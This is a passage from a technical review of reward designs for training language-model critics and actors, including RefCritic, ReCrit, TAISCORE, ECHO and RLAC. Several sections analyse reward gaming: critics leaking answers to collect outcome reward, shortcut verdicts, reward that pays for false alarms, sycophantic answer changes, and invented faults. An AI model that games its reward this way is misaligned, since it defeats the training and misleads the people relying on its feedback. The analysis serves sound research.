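Xi and colleagues tested SuperCorrect, an earlier method that uses DPO with a stronger model's critiques as the preferred examples and the weaker model's own as the rejected ones. On grade-school math, revisions with its critic were correct 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for Critique-RL. But the critic judged only 62.2 percent of drafts correctly, compared with 87.4 percent for Critique-RL. They suspect this is because the weaker model's critiques of such easy problems were often as good as the stronger model's. The result bears directly on Anagent, which also treats every critique by its weaker model as a wrong answer.

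The two-stage idea has since spread to other tasks. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, use it to train a model that writes, critiques and revises interactive web pages. Its critic reads the code without running it and predicts which requirements the page meets. A browser then supplies the true results. The verdict reward is

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1,$$

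where $a_{\text{fail}}$ and $a_{\text{pass}}$ are the critic's accuracies on failed and satisfied requirements. Always predicting failure earns $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so the shortcut no longer pays. After 15 training steps, the reward also includes the average improvement over several revisions. Qwen3.5-9B's score on one benchmark rose by 11.3 points, but the same training also taught the model to write and revise pages. Meng and colleagues report that the critic benefited from having both rewards and from introducing them in this order.

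### RefCritic: when better verdicts don't help

*RefCritic* starts from the opposite failure, a critic that judges answers more accurately but barely helps the actor improve them. It used SFT to train a critic for Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques by a larger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On AIME25, the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the critic's verdicts rose from 51.8 to 80.6 percent, but the actor's score after revision rose only from 14.5 to 15.0. Many of the critiques reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, and others found the error but gave only vague advice about fixing it.

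RefCritic therefore combines a verdict reward, $R_j$, with a revision reward, $R_r$:

$$R = R_j + \lambda R_r, \qquad R_r = \begin{cases} k/m & \text{if the draft is wrong and the critic says so} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ is the number of correct revisions out of $m = 8$. If the critic rejects a wrong draft and six of the eight revisions are right, it earns 1.75 when $\lambda$ is 1. It earns 1 for approving a right draft and nothing for a false alarm, even a harmless one. Rejecting a wrong draft can earn more than approving a right one, so the reward still slightly favors objecting. If half of the revisions usually succeed, objecting has the higher expected reward unless the critic thinks the draft has more than a 60 percent chance of being right.

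Sampling eight revisions per critique is expensive, so the developers set $\lambda$ to 0 for the first 600 steps and to 1 for the last 300. These are the AIME25 scores after one critique and revision:

| Training | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 49.1 |
| Untrained critic | 14.5 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 51.3 |
| SFT, then verdict reward | 18.5 | 55.1 |
| SFT, then verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 56.3 |

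The full method gained 6.8 points for the first model and 7.2 for the second, a reasoning model. More than half of each gain was already present after training with the verdict reward. One reason is that the actor revises only the drafts that the critic rejects, so better verdicts improve the result even if the advice stays the same.

The last stage also included 300 more training steps. To separate their effect from that of the revision reward, the developers trained Qwen2.5-14B for the same number of extra steps on verdicts alone, and it scored 19.6. The revision reward itself therefore added 1.6 points. There is less evidence that the reward helped the reasoning model, whose score fell from 73.5 to 72.8 on the previous year's competition and stayed level on a set of olympiad problems.

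The critics learned to locate errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the reasoning model's average F1 score rose from 68.8 to 77.1, although it was never trained on labels for individual steps. Critiques also grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for Qwen2.5-14B.

### Right verdicts by luck

A critic that guesses will reach the right verdict half the time when the data is balanced. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes rewarding the verdict noisy. A solver rarely reaches the right answer to a math problem by luck, but a critic can easily reach the right verdict with nonsense reasoning, and it then gets the same reward as a critic that found the real mistake.

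A critique receives a reward of 0.7 for a right verdict. The model also revises its answer $n$ times using the critique, and $k$ of the revisions are correct. The critique receives an extra $0.7\,k/n$ if it judged the answer wrong, or $0.1\,k/n$ if it judged it correct. A critique that blames the wrong step should lead to fewer correct revisions and so receive a smaller reward.

Using more revisions per critique should give a more accurate estimate, for the same reason as in MultiCritique, but Yang and colleagues used only one to save computing time. Both the model's answers and its verdicts still improved. This experiment shows only that one noisy check is better than none, and the case for repeated sampling here is theoretical.

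The extra term has its own weakness. If the critic wrongly rejects a right answer and the revision is still right, the critic receives a reward of 0.7, compared with at most 0.8 for approving the answer. When the actor seldom abandons right answers, false alarms therefore reduce the critic's reward very little.

### ReCrit: training the actor to take criticism

All of these rewards depend on how the actor responds to a critique, and actors often respond badly. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, train the actor instead of the critic. The model answers a science question and then receives a stock message that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses agreement. The message says nothing about the question itself, so the model has to decide from its own reasoning whether to change its answer. The reward depends on both answers:

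| First answer | Second answer | Name | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

The model's reward is 1.1 higher if it corrects a wrong answer than if it leaves it wrong, and 1.6 lower if it changes a right answer to a wrong one than if it keeps it. In the terms used above, $G_w$ is 1.1 and $G_r$ is 1.6, so the model should need more evidence to change an answer than it would under a reward for correct final answers. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to try again. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues raised this penalty to 0.4, the model corrected fewer wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

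If these weights also applied to the first answer, a model could get more reward by starting with a mistake, because fixing a wrong answer earns 1.0 while being right throughout earns 0.6. Xu, Zhou and colleagues mainly train the second answer, and the accuracy of first answers stayed about the same.

Average accuracy after feedback, across tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, rose from 38.2 to 51.5 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.4 to 55.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. The larger model's results show where the gain came from:

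| Version | Accuracy after feedback | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 45.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Reward based on both answers | 50.1 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| With the weights above | 51.2 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| With more weight on the second answer | 53.0 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| With a finalization module | 55.6 | 13.5 | 4.6 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its mind more often, but the extra corrections and mistakes canceled out. Basing the reward on both the first and final answers produced a net gain. The effect of the last step, adding the finalization module, is harder to credit to the reward because the module is a separate model that reasons about the question again before answering. It added many corrections but also more than doubled the number of correct answers that became wrong.

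ReCrit trains the model to recheck its work without giving in to pressure. It can't teach the model to distinguish a good critique from a bad one, because its messages are never informative. It is an open question whether a model trained this way would also make better use of a trained critic, and pairing it with a critic like CTRL's would be a natural test.

### When the critic gives the answer away

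Suppose the answer to a math problem is 42 and the actor wrote 36. The critic could write "the answer is 42", and the actor could copy it. The revision would be correct, so the critique would earn the full outcome reward without identifying any mistake.

Most of these systems do little to stop the critic from giving away the answer. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, but its reward doesn't penalize them. RefCritic's prompt also forbids revealing the answer, and its developers used rules to remove SFT examples that risked giving away the solution. But its reward doesn't discourage leaks during reinforcement learning, when the incentive to leak is strongest. Xi and colleagues describe no safeguard for Critique-RL. They had GPT-4o review 600 critiques that had led to corrections, and it rated 93.3 percent of them high-quality, but a critique can explain a mistake well and still state the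 answer. In Yang and colleagues' system, the same model is both critic and actor, so a leak amounts to solving the problem again. Only ReCrit rules out leaks, because its stock messages don't contain the answer.

A ban is also hard to define for code. One of CTRL's published critiques concerns a problem about numbers arranged in a circle, where the program has to decide whether a list of equal and unequal neighbors is consistent. The critic recommends a union-find structure, which keeps track of which items belong together, and explains step by step how to use it. The critique contains no code but supplies most of the solution's design, and a programmer might still call it good feedback.

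If the only goal is a correct final answer, a leaked solution does no harm by itself. But a critic that leaks solutions is acting as a second solver, so the fair comparison is with its own direct attempts at the problem. CTRL's results with GPT-4o suggest that its critic does more than supply solutions. The critic's original model passed only 7.9 percent of the CodeContests problems, so its solutions would probably have done little to help GPT-4o, which passed 20.6 percent. However, reinforcement learning may also have made the critic a better programmer, and Xie and colleagues don't report how many problems it could solve alone.

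Leaks matter more when the critic is meant to help people check a model's work. A critique that says only "42" doesn't show a reader why 36 was wrong, and a confident wrong answer could mislead them. Leaks also matter if the critic will later work on tasks without checkable answers, such as those Kim and colleagues study, because it would have no short answer to pass on.

The problem would be easy to measure in mathematics. Researchers could count how often a critique contains the correct answer when the draft does not, then delete the answer from those critiques and have the actor revise again. If the actor still fixed most of the drafts it had fixed before, the critic would be explaining mistakes. If it no longer fixed them, the critic would mainly be supplying answers, and developers could withhold the outcome reward from any critique that contained one.

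## TAISCORE: checking that the critique caused the improvement

Leaked answers are less of a concern in creative writing and research reports, but it's hard to tell whether the critique is what made a revision better than the draft. Kim and colleagues designed a reward called TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score) to deal with this.

### Misplaced credit

An actor may improve its draft on a second attempt even if the critique was useless, and it may fail to improve the draft after a sound critique because it can't carry out the advice. A filter that only compares scores before and after revision, as Anagent's does on one reading, keeps the useless critique and discards the sound one.

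*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared models that wrote themselves feedback between attempts with models that just tried again. The self-written feedback changed final accuracy by −1.2 to +8.7 points, depending on the task, so improvement over several attempts is weak evidence that feedback helped. Feedback from the best available teacher added 9.2 to 16.6 points over plain retries, but this range is optimistic because it uses the best teacher for each model.

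Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied cases where sound feedback fails to correct a model's answer. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the right answers and had it write feedback for models that had answered wrongly, masking the final answer whenever it appeared. Even after ten rounds, the models were less accurate than they would have been if they had used all the good feedback. For two versions of Claude 3.7, between 63 and 100 percent of the remaining errors occurred because the model didn't use clear and accurate feedback. A model classified the errors, but human annotators agreed with it 96 percent of the time. The tested models date from early 2025, so the rates may be lower now.

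How much misplaced credit matters depends on how developers use the comparison. If an actor improves 70 percent of drafts with no critique and 75 percent with a particular kind of critique, a filter would keep most of those critiques, although they add only five percentage points. GRPO is less affected, because all the critiques it compares share the benefit of a second attempt. But with one revision per critique, a weak critique can still score well by chance, and a reward that discounted chance improvements would be less noisy.

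### Larger critics and larger actors

Before training anything, Kim and colleagues used 1,000 tasks from the WritingBench benchmark to test whether a critique's usefulness depends more on the critic or on the actor. In one comparison, they kept the draft and the actor fixed and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. In the other, they kept the draft and the critique fixed and had a larger model write the revision.

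A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, rated the quality of each critique without seeing the revision. It also rated adherence, which is how fully the revision carried out the critique. The gain is the rise in the WritingBench score from draft to revision. The table gives differences on a ten-point scale, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B):

| What changed | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
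|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B, with Qwen3-4B revising | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B, with Qwen3-8B revising | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B, with Qwen3-32B revising | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B, with Llama-3.2-3B revising | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B, with Llama-3.1-8B revising | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Reviser, Qwen, 4B to 32B | same | +1.30 | +0.38 |
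| Reviser, Qwen, 8B to 32B | same | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Reviser, Llama, 3B to 70B | same | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Reviser, Llama, 8B to 70B | same | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics helped a little in all five comparisons, but the smallest gain from a larger reviser was more than twice the largest gain from a larger critic. One reason may be that the larger critics' feedback was only slightly better, according to the judge's ratings.

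Some of the larger critics' advice was also too ambitious. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, the 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and Qwen3-8B largely did so. The 32B critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge scored the 32B critique higher for quality (9.00 versus 8.33) but much lower for adherence (3.50 versus 8.75), because the actor adopted only scattered pieces of it. In another case, the larger critic asked for a love poem of 12 to 14 lines and the actor wrote 17. These cases show how the mismatch happens, but Kim and colleagues picked them for that purpose, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

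Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found the same pattern on planning, summarization, logic puzzles, code optimization and story writing. They varied the size of the model in one role at a time, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and kept the other models at 32 billion. On four of the tasks, changing the critic's size moved the score by 4 to 9 points, and changing the reviser's size moved it by 13 to 50. The fifth task is scored on a different scale but shows a similar contrast.

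A small reviser could also make the draft worse. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revision was worse on average than the draft. Yang, Harris and colleagues read 50 failures by the smallest reviser and found that in 41 of them it had changed parts of the draft that were already right, although the critique wasn't misleading.

Even with the smallest critic, revisions scored 4 to 11 points higher on average than revisions made without a critique. The experiments didn't test generic feedback, so any text that tells the reviser to change something might produce some of this gain.

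### How TAISCORE scores a critique

To compute TAISCORE, a judge model reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It first gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- Critique quality: is the critique faithful to the draft, specific, important and actionable?
- Uptake: does the revision follow the critique?
- Targeted gain: is the revision better on the issue that the critique raised?
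- Faithfulness: do the critique and the revision stay with the original request?

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, the only score used as a reward. The four diagnostic scores come first and are meant to guide the judge's reasoning, but no formula combines them into the final score. The judge is prompted to give a low score if the critique is vague or if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

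Suppose a user wants a letter asking the council to keep a library open, and the draft never mentions what the town would lose. Here are four invented critiques, with the rewards and GRPO advantages they might get from TAISCORE and from a reward that compares only the revision and the draft:

| Critique | What the actor does | Outcome reward | Advantage | TAISCORE | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
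| A: name the services that would end | Names them | 1 | +0.90 | 9 | +1.57 |
| B: improve the flow | Happens to name them | 1 | +0.90 | 4 | −0.39 |
| C: rebuild the letter around three residents and a costed alternative | Adds one vague anecdote | 0.5 | −0.30 | 5 | 0.00 |
| D: make it longer | Pads it | 0 | −1.51 | 2 | −1.18 |

The outcome reward increases the likelihood of A and B equally. TAISCORE makes A more likely and B less likely, because B did not contribute to the improvement.

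Critique C may be the best advice of the four, but TAISCORE still gives it a middling score because this actor couldn't carry it out. Kim and colleagues intend this, since they define a useful critique as one that helps a particular actor. So TAISCORE removes undeserved credit, but it gives only partial credit to sound advice that fails. That is reasonable if the actor is the critic's only reader. It also gives the critic an incentive to ask for easy changes, and only the judge's view of what is important counteracts it.

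### What the critique itself contributes

Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both the critic and the actor. They trained the critic with GRPO, using four critiques of each draft and one revision per critique. They then tested the critic by giving the actor different kinds of feedback on the same WritingBench drafts, which averaged 72.33 out of 100. They included every revision in the results, even the bad ones.

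| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain over draft | Gain beyond no critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 | |
| The same generic critique every time | 73.34 | +1.01 | +0.04 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of another example | 72.88 | +0.55 | −0.42 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 | +1.49 | +0.52 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | +1.90 | +0.93 |
| Critic rewarded for outcome only | 74.44 | +2.11 | +1.14 |
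| Critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.11 | +2.78 | +1.81 |

The actor got about a third of the full gain by trying again without a critique. Generic advice added almost nothing to that. Critiques written for other examples led to worse revisions than no critique did, but those revisions were still better than the drafts on average. A filter that only compares the draft with the revision would therefore probably accept many of these mismatched critiques.

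The matched critiques beat the best of these controls by 1.77 points, so their comments on the particular draft must have mattered. Specific feedback also matters on a task with checkable answers. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated ordinary language into signal temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements that involve time. Replacing specific feedback with a message like "wrong, try again" lowered accuracy by 9.6 to 26.5 points across four models.

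Subtracting the gain from a second attempt without a critique makes the relative differences between critics larger. TAISCORE's critic has 1.3 times the raw gain of the critic rewarded for outcomes. After the subtraction, it has 1.6 times that critic's gain and about three and a half times the gain of the much larger untrained critic.

It's less clear that attribution explains the lead over the outcome reward. That reward has only three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, while TAISCORE has ten. If 80 percent of revisions beat their drafts, all four critiques in a group would get a reward of 1 about 41 percent of the time, and the critic would learn nothing from those groups. A fairer comparison would have the judge rate the improvement from 1 to 10 without seeing the critique, or average several revisions as RCO does. The existing comparison also lacks an untrained Qwen3-8B critic, so we can't tell how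 much of the 2.78 points came from training.

### Training the actor alongside the critic

The revisions can also teach the actor to write better first drafts. Kim and colleagues had the judge compare each revision with its draft, in random order and without the critique. When the revision won, they used it as the preferred text in a DPO pair and the draft as the rejected one. The judge didn't need to see the critique here, because a better text is a good example for the actor whatever caused the improvement.

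As the actor improves, it makes different mistakes and can follow harder advice. Kim and colleagues therefore alternate between training the critic and training the actor for three rounds. In each round, the critic trains on 2,000 prompts with the current actor, then the actor trains on 2,000 pairs made with the updated critic. The other versions train on the same amount of data in a single stage.

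They also trained critics with TAISCORE for two smaller actors, then used those critics to make training pairs for Qwen3-8B. These are the WritingBench scores of the Qwen3-8B actor after training:

| Critic used to make the pairs | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.33 | |
| TAISCORE, tailored to Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 | +2.29 |
| TAISCORE, tailored to Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | +2.75 |
| Rewarded for critique quality | 75.18 | +2.85 |
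| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | +3.08 |
| Rewarded for outcome only | 75.63 | +3.30 |
| TAISCORE, tailored to Qwen3-8B | 75.96 | +3.63 |
| TAISCORE, three alternating rounds | 76.72 | +4.39 |

Matching the critic to the actor seems to matter more than the choice of reward. The two critics trained with TAISCORE for other actors did worse than both the untrained 120B model and the critic trained for the actor being critiqued with an outcome-only reward.

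The critics differ less here than in direct revision. The untrained 120B critic achieved about half of TAISCORE's gain in direct revision and 85 percent of it here. This is probably because only successful revisions became training pairs, which hides how often a critic's advice fails.

Alternating added another 0.76 points. The reported error margins are about 0.1, but they come from sampling the same trained model three times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

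Three university students compared the outputs on 50 of the prompts without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the TAISCORE-trained actor 42 to 3 over the original actor and 35 to 7 over the actor trained with the untrained 120B critic. They also preferred the version with alternating rounds 36 to 5 over the single-stage version. The remaining prompts were ties or had no majority. The large margin for alternating rounds makes their benefit more convincing than the scores alone do. But the students didn't compare TAISCORE with the outcome-only reward, so there is no human evidence that checking attribution helps.

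### One judge for several jobs

The same model, gpt-oss-120B, computes the critic's reward and picks the actor's training pairs. If that model has a bias, the critic and the actor could both learn to satisfy the bias. Two of the benchmarks use other judges, which offers some protection. On the part of HelloBench that tests creative long-form text, where GPT-4o-mini is the judge, scores rose from 39.1 to 54.6.

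Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts, using the same instructions. The two judges agreed on the top choice for 89.5 percent of prompts. That figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because it counts overlapping ties. If each judge picked two of the four revisions at random to tie for first place, their choices would overlap 83 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues don't report the number of ties.

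The judges agreed on 77.9 percent of the pairs where both had a clear preference. Random choices would match 50 percent of the time, so 77.9 percent is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judge models, found that correcting for chance lowered agreement by 34 to 41 points on one standard test. Two of those models repeated their verdicts very consistently but strongly favored answers because of the order in which the answers appeared.

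Agreement between two judges can't show that either is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake itself, and two judges may share the mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with known labels. The judges were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56.

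Leading commercial models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of only 0.07). Neither figure clearly applies to Claude and gpt-oss-120B. Only gpt-oss-120B is open-weight, but it is much larger than the open-weight judges in that test, which had at most nine billion parameters.

The check also used Qwen3-8B as both critic and actor, apparently before training. Judges that agree about ordinary critiques may disagree once the critic has learned, over 6,000 training prompts, what one of them rewards. Rescoring revisions from the end of training would test this.

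Kim and colleagues could test attribution more directly by taking revisions that the actor wrote without a critique, pairing each with a critique the actor never saw, and having the judge score uptake. A high score would mean that the judge credits a critique for changes that only match it. This error could be common, because an actor often fixes the most obvious fault unprompted and a good critic will often name the same fault.

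### ECHO: when a fixed critic goes out of date

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a system that trains an actor and a critic together on tasks with many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website or running simulated science experiments. The actor attempts a task and receives a score between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the actor tries again with each one. Both models then learn through GRPO.

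The critic's reward depends on the first score, $s_0$, and the score after the critique, $s_1$:

$$r = \int_{s_0}^{s_1} \frac{ds}{1 - s + \eta} = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1$$

The weight inside the integral grows as the score approaches 1. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 gives 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.29. A fall over the same range gives the same amount with a minus sign.

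GRPO removes much of this effect. All eight critiques in a group share the same first attempt, so the term with $s_0$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale. What remains is that the reward stretches the differences between high scores within a group. Suppose four retries score 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0:

| Score after critique | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
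|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, plain gain | −1.69 | +0.24 | +0.56 | +0.88 |
| Advantage, ECHO's reward | −1.51 | −0.13 | +0.38 | +1.25 |

ECHO's reward pushes harder toward a perfect score and no longer encourages the critique that led to 0.8. With Qwen3-4B, replacing this reward with the plain gain lowered the final score from 90.0 to 86.7 on the shopping task and from 82.9 to 78.6 on the science task. Li, Jiang and colleagues expected the reward to matter more for shopping, where scores are closer to the ceiling. It did for a second model, but Qwen3-4B's score fell more on the science task.

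To check that the critiques caused the improvement, TAISCORE compared retries after a critique with plain retries. Late in training, a critique raised the shopping score by 7.5 points, while a plain retry raised it by 0.2. On the science task, the gains were 3.8 and 0.3. The critic had seen the official score and the scoring rules, but plain retries included neither, so some of the benefit may come from information about how the task is graded. Giving plain retries the score and the rules would separate the effect of that information from the effect of the critique itself.

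The critic's advice changed as the actor improved. Early on, 62 percent of critiques on the shopping task gave general guidance and 13 percent pointed out a precise error. By the end, these shares were 9 and 42 percent. A fixed critic can't adapt in this way, and its feedback may become redundant or misleading. With Qwen3-4B, freezing the critic had these effects:

| Training | Shopping | Household tasks | Science | Search |
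|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

On household and science tasks, using the frozen critic was worse than using no critic. But the critic seems to have been frozen from the start, so it had no training for these tasks. Its poor performance could therefore come from this lack of training, from going out of date as the actor changed, or from both. Training a critic with the early actor and freezing it halfway through would isolate the effect of going out of date.

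### RLAC: checking the fault instead of the revision

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the attribution problem because the critic's reward doesn't depend on a revision. The critic names one fault that the actor's output probably has, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program will fail. An outside checker then decides whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic wins, and otherwise the actor wins.

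An output is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, which is the same as passing the check it is most likely to fail. Training therefore becomes a game in which the critic looks for that check:

$$\max_{\text{actor}}\; \min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y, c)\right]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if output $y$ passes the check $c$ that the critic names, and 0 if it fails. DPO trains both models on their wins and losses.

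For biographies, the checker first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, then looks it up on Wikipedia. Without the first step, the critic could win by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the actor.

An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate claims, so checking only the suspicious ones saves a lot of work. With Qwen3-8B, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checks every claim reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

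Wu and colleagues also tried a frozen critic, using Qwen3-4B. The share of correct claims was 82.5 percent, compared with 81.7 percent with a critic that kept learning, but the actor achieved this by writing less. Its biographies had 17.8 correct claims on average, compared with 21.6. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent as the actor learned to avoid them. With the critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39 percent. Unlike ECHO's final scores, this decline is direct evidence that the critic went out of date.

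The method depends heavily on the checker. When random verdicts replaced the checker's, the actor ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The method also works only for faults that something outside the two models can confirm. The draft letter about the library contained no false claim, and looking things up on Wikipedia wouldn't reveal that the letter had left out what the town would lose.

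## Risks of learning from weaker and from stronger critics

A critic that is weaker than the actor may lead it to replace a good answer with a worse one. A stronger critic makes fewer such mistakes, but a model that learns from it can copy its habits and miss the same errors, even as it gains skill. Filtering critiques by whether they improve the output is a reasonable defense against the first risk but does much less to prevent the second.

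### Criticizing without being able to solve

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a weaker model to improve a stronger one. They argue that criticizing is easier than solving a task or judging a finished answer, because the critic only has to suggest a direction that isn't misleading. It doesn't need to know the right answer or find every mistake.

Suppose a problem asks how many ways six people can sit around a round table, and the actor answers 720. A critic that can't solve the problem might still write, "Does rotating everyone by one seat make a new arrangement?" The actor can then divide by six and get 120.

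Jin and colleagues first tried this without any training. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) wrote and revised the answers, and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) wrote the critiques. They tested the models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit.

They also picked one critique per question and reused it for every attempt. Where such critiques existed, the "helpful" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "misleading" critique had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

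| Critique | GPQA, 1 attempt | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 1 attempt | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.51 | 83.84 | 61.61 | 77.82 |
| A new one for each answer | 51.99 | 90.40 | 72.11 | 90.76 |
| Helpful, reused | 51.52 | 92.42 | 73.81 | 90.94 |
| Random, reused | 51.99 | 87.37 | 71.29 | 88.54 |
| Misleading, reused | 51.52 | 83.33 | 68.29 | 87.99 |

With one attempt per GPQA question, Phi-4 solved about three more questions with critiques than without, which could be chance. The gain looks larger over sixteen attempts, but a question then counts as solved if any of the sixteen answers is right. GPQA questions have four options, so sixteen random guesses would include the right answer 99 percent of the time. Critiques could therefore raise this score just by making Phi-4 vary its answers. Reusing one critique probably makes the answers less varied, which may partly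 explain why Phi-4 solved one fewer question with misleading critiques than with none.

The gain of 10.5 points on one attempt at IFEval is more convincing, but much of it may come from the second attempt rather than from the critique. Jin and colleagues report no test in which Phi-4 revised its answers without a critique, and over sixteen attempts even misleading critiques beat no critique by 10 points.

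The scores for one attempt are also odd. Jin and colleagues describe having only one critique to choose from at that point, so the helpful, random and misleading critiques should be the same, but the IFEval scores for the three range from 68.29 to 73.81. Either chance can move these scores by several points, or the selection worked differently from the description.

In a third test, Qwen3-1.7B critiqued a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on 60 competition mathematics problems. The larger model's score rose from 43 problems to 45, although the critic could solve only 24 by itself. A gain of two problems is weak evidence, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that larger critics help only slightly more than smaller ones.

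### Learning to answer as if it had read the critique

Running a critic on every answer is slow and expensive, so Jin and colleagues train the actor to produce, without a critique, what it would have produced with one. They call this on-policy critique distillation. "On-policy" means the actor trains on answers it wrote itself, and "distillation" means training one model to match another's predictions.

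1. The actor writes eight answers to each question, and the weak critic critiques each one.
2. The actor revises each answer using its critique.
3. A two-part filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.
4. The actor trains on the answers whose critiques passed, then writes new answers for the next round.

In the fourth step, the same model plays two parts. The teacher is a copy that has the critique $f$ in its prompt, and the student is a copy that doesn't. Both read the original answer $y$ to question $x$ one token at a time and predict the next token. Training reduces the difference between their predictions:

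$$L = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Only the student changes in response to this loss.

The draft about Systems A and B gave 68.2 where the table had 58.2. Suppose the critique is "check the long-document figures against the table". Just before that figure, the student might give 68.2 a probability of 70 percent and 58.2 a probability of 30 percent. The teacher, having read the critique, might give them 20 and 80 percent. If each figure is one token, the loss there is

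$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.58.$$

At a word that the critique doesn't affect, the two predictions match and the loss is zero. The training signal is therefore strongest where the critique matters, unlike in SFT.

But the teacher passes on everything the critique changes, which may include more than the correction. If critiques make the actor sound more hesitant, the student will learn to sound more hesitant too.

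The filter tests whether a critique helps the actor revise, which differs slightly from how the teacher uses it. The actor reads the whole answer and then the critique, while the teacher reads the critique and only the part of the answer before the current token. A critique such as "Your last step contradicts your second" could lead to a good revision but be of little use to the teacher before it reaches the last step.

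### Peak and final scores

For the science test, Jin and colleagues split the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set into 129 for training and 121 for testing. The actor was Qwen3-4B and the critic was Qwen3-1.7B. For IFEval, they trained Phi-4 on 2,500 instructions, with critiques from a fine-tuned Phi-4-mini. The actor answered each test question eight times without a critique.

| Measure | Before training | Highest | Final |
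|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, average accuracy | 38.22 | 42.67 | 39.26 |
| GPQA, at least one of eight right | 70.25 | 76.86 | 76.86 |
| IFEval, average accuracy | 61.60 | 68.74 | 68.69 |
| IFEval, at least one of eight right | 75.97 | 80.41 | 78.19 |

The average GPQA score finished only one point above where it started. The peak of 42.67 is the best of ten evaluations on the test questions, so luck inflates it. All ten beat the starting score, by 2.3 points on average, but they tested successive versions of one model on the same 121 questions, so a gain of that size is hard to distinguish from chance.

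The IFEval gain was larger and lasted to the end of training. It was about two thirds of the improvement untrained Phi-4 got from reading a critique and revising, and the trained model gets it in a single draft. Critique distillation therefore seems to work for following instructions, but the evidence that it works for scientific reasoning is weak.

### The filter needs an answer key

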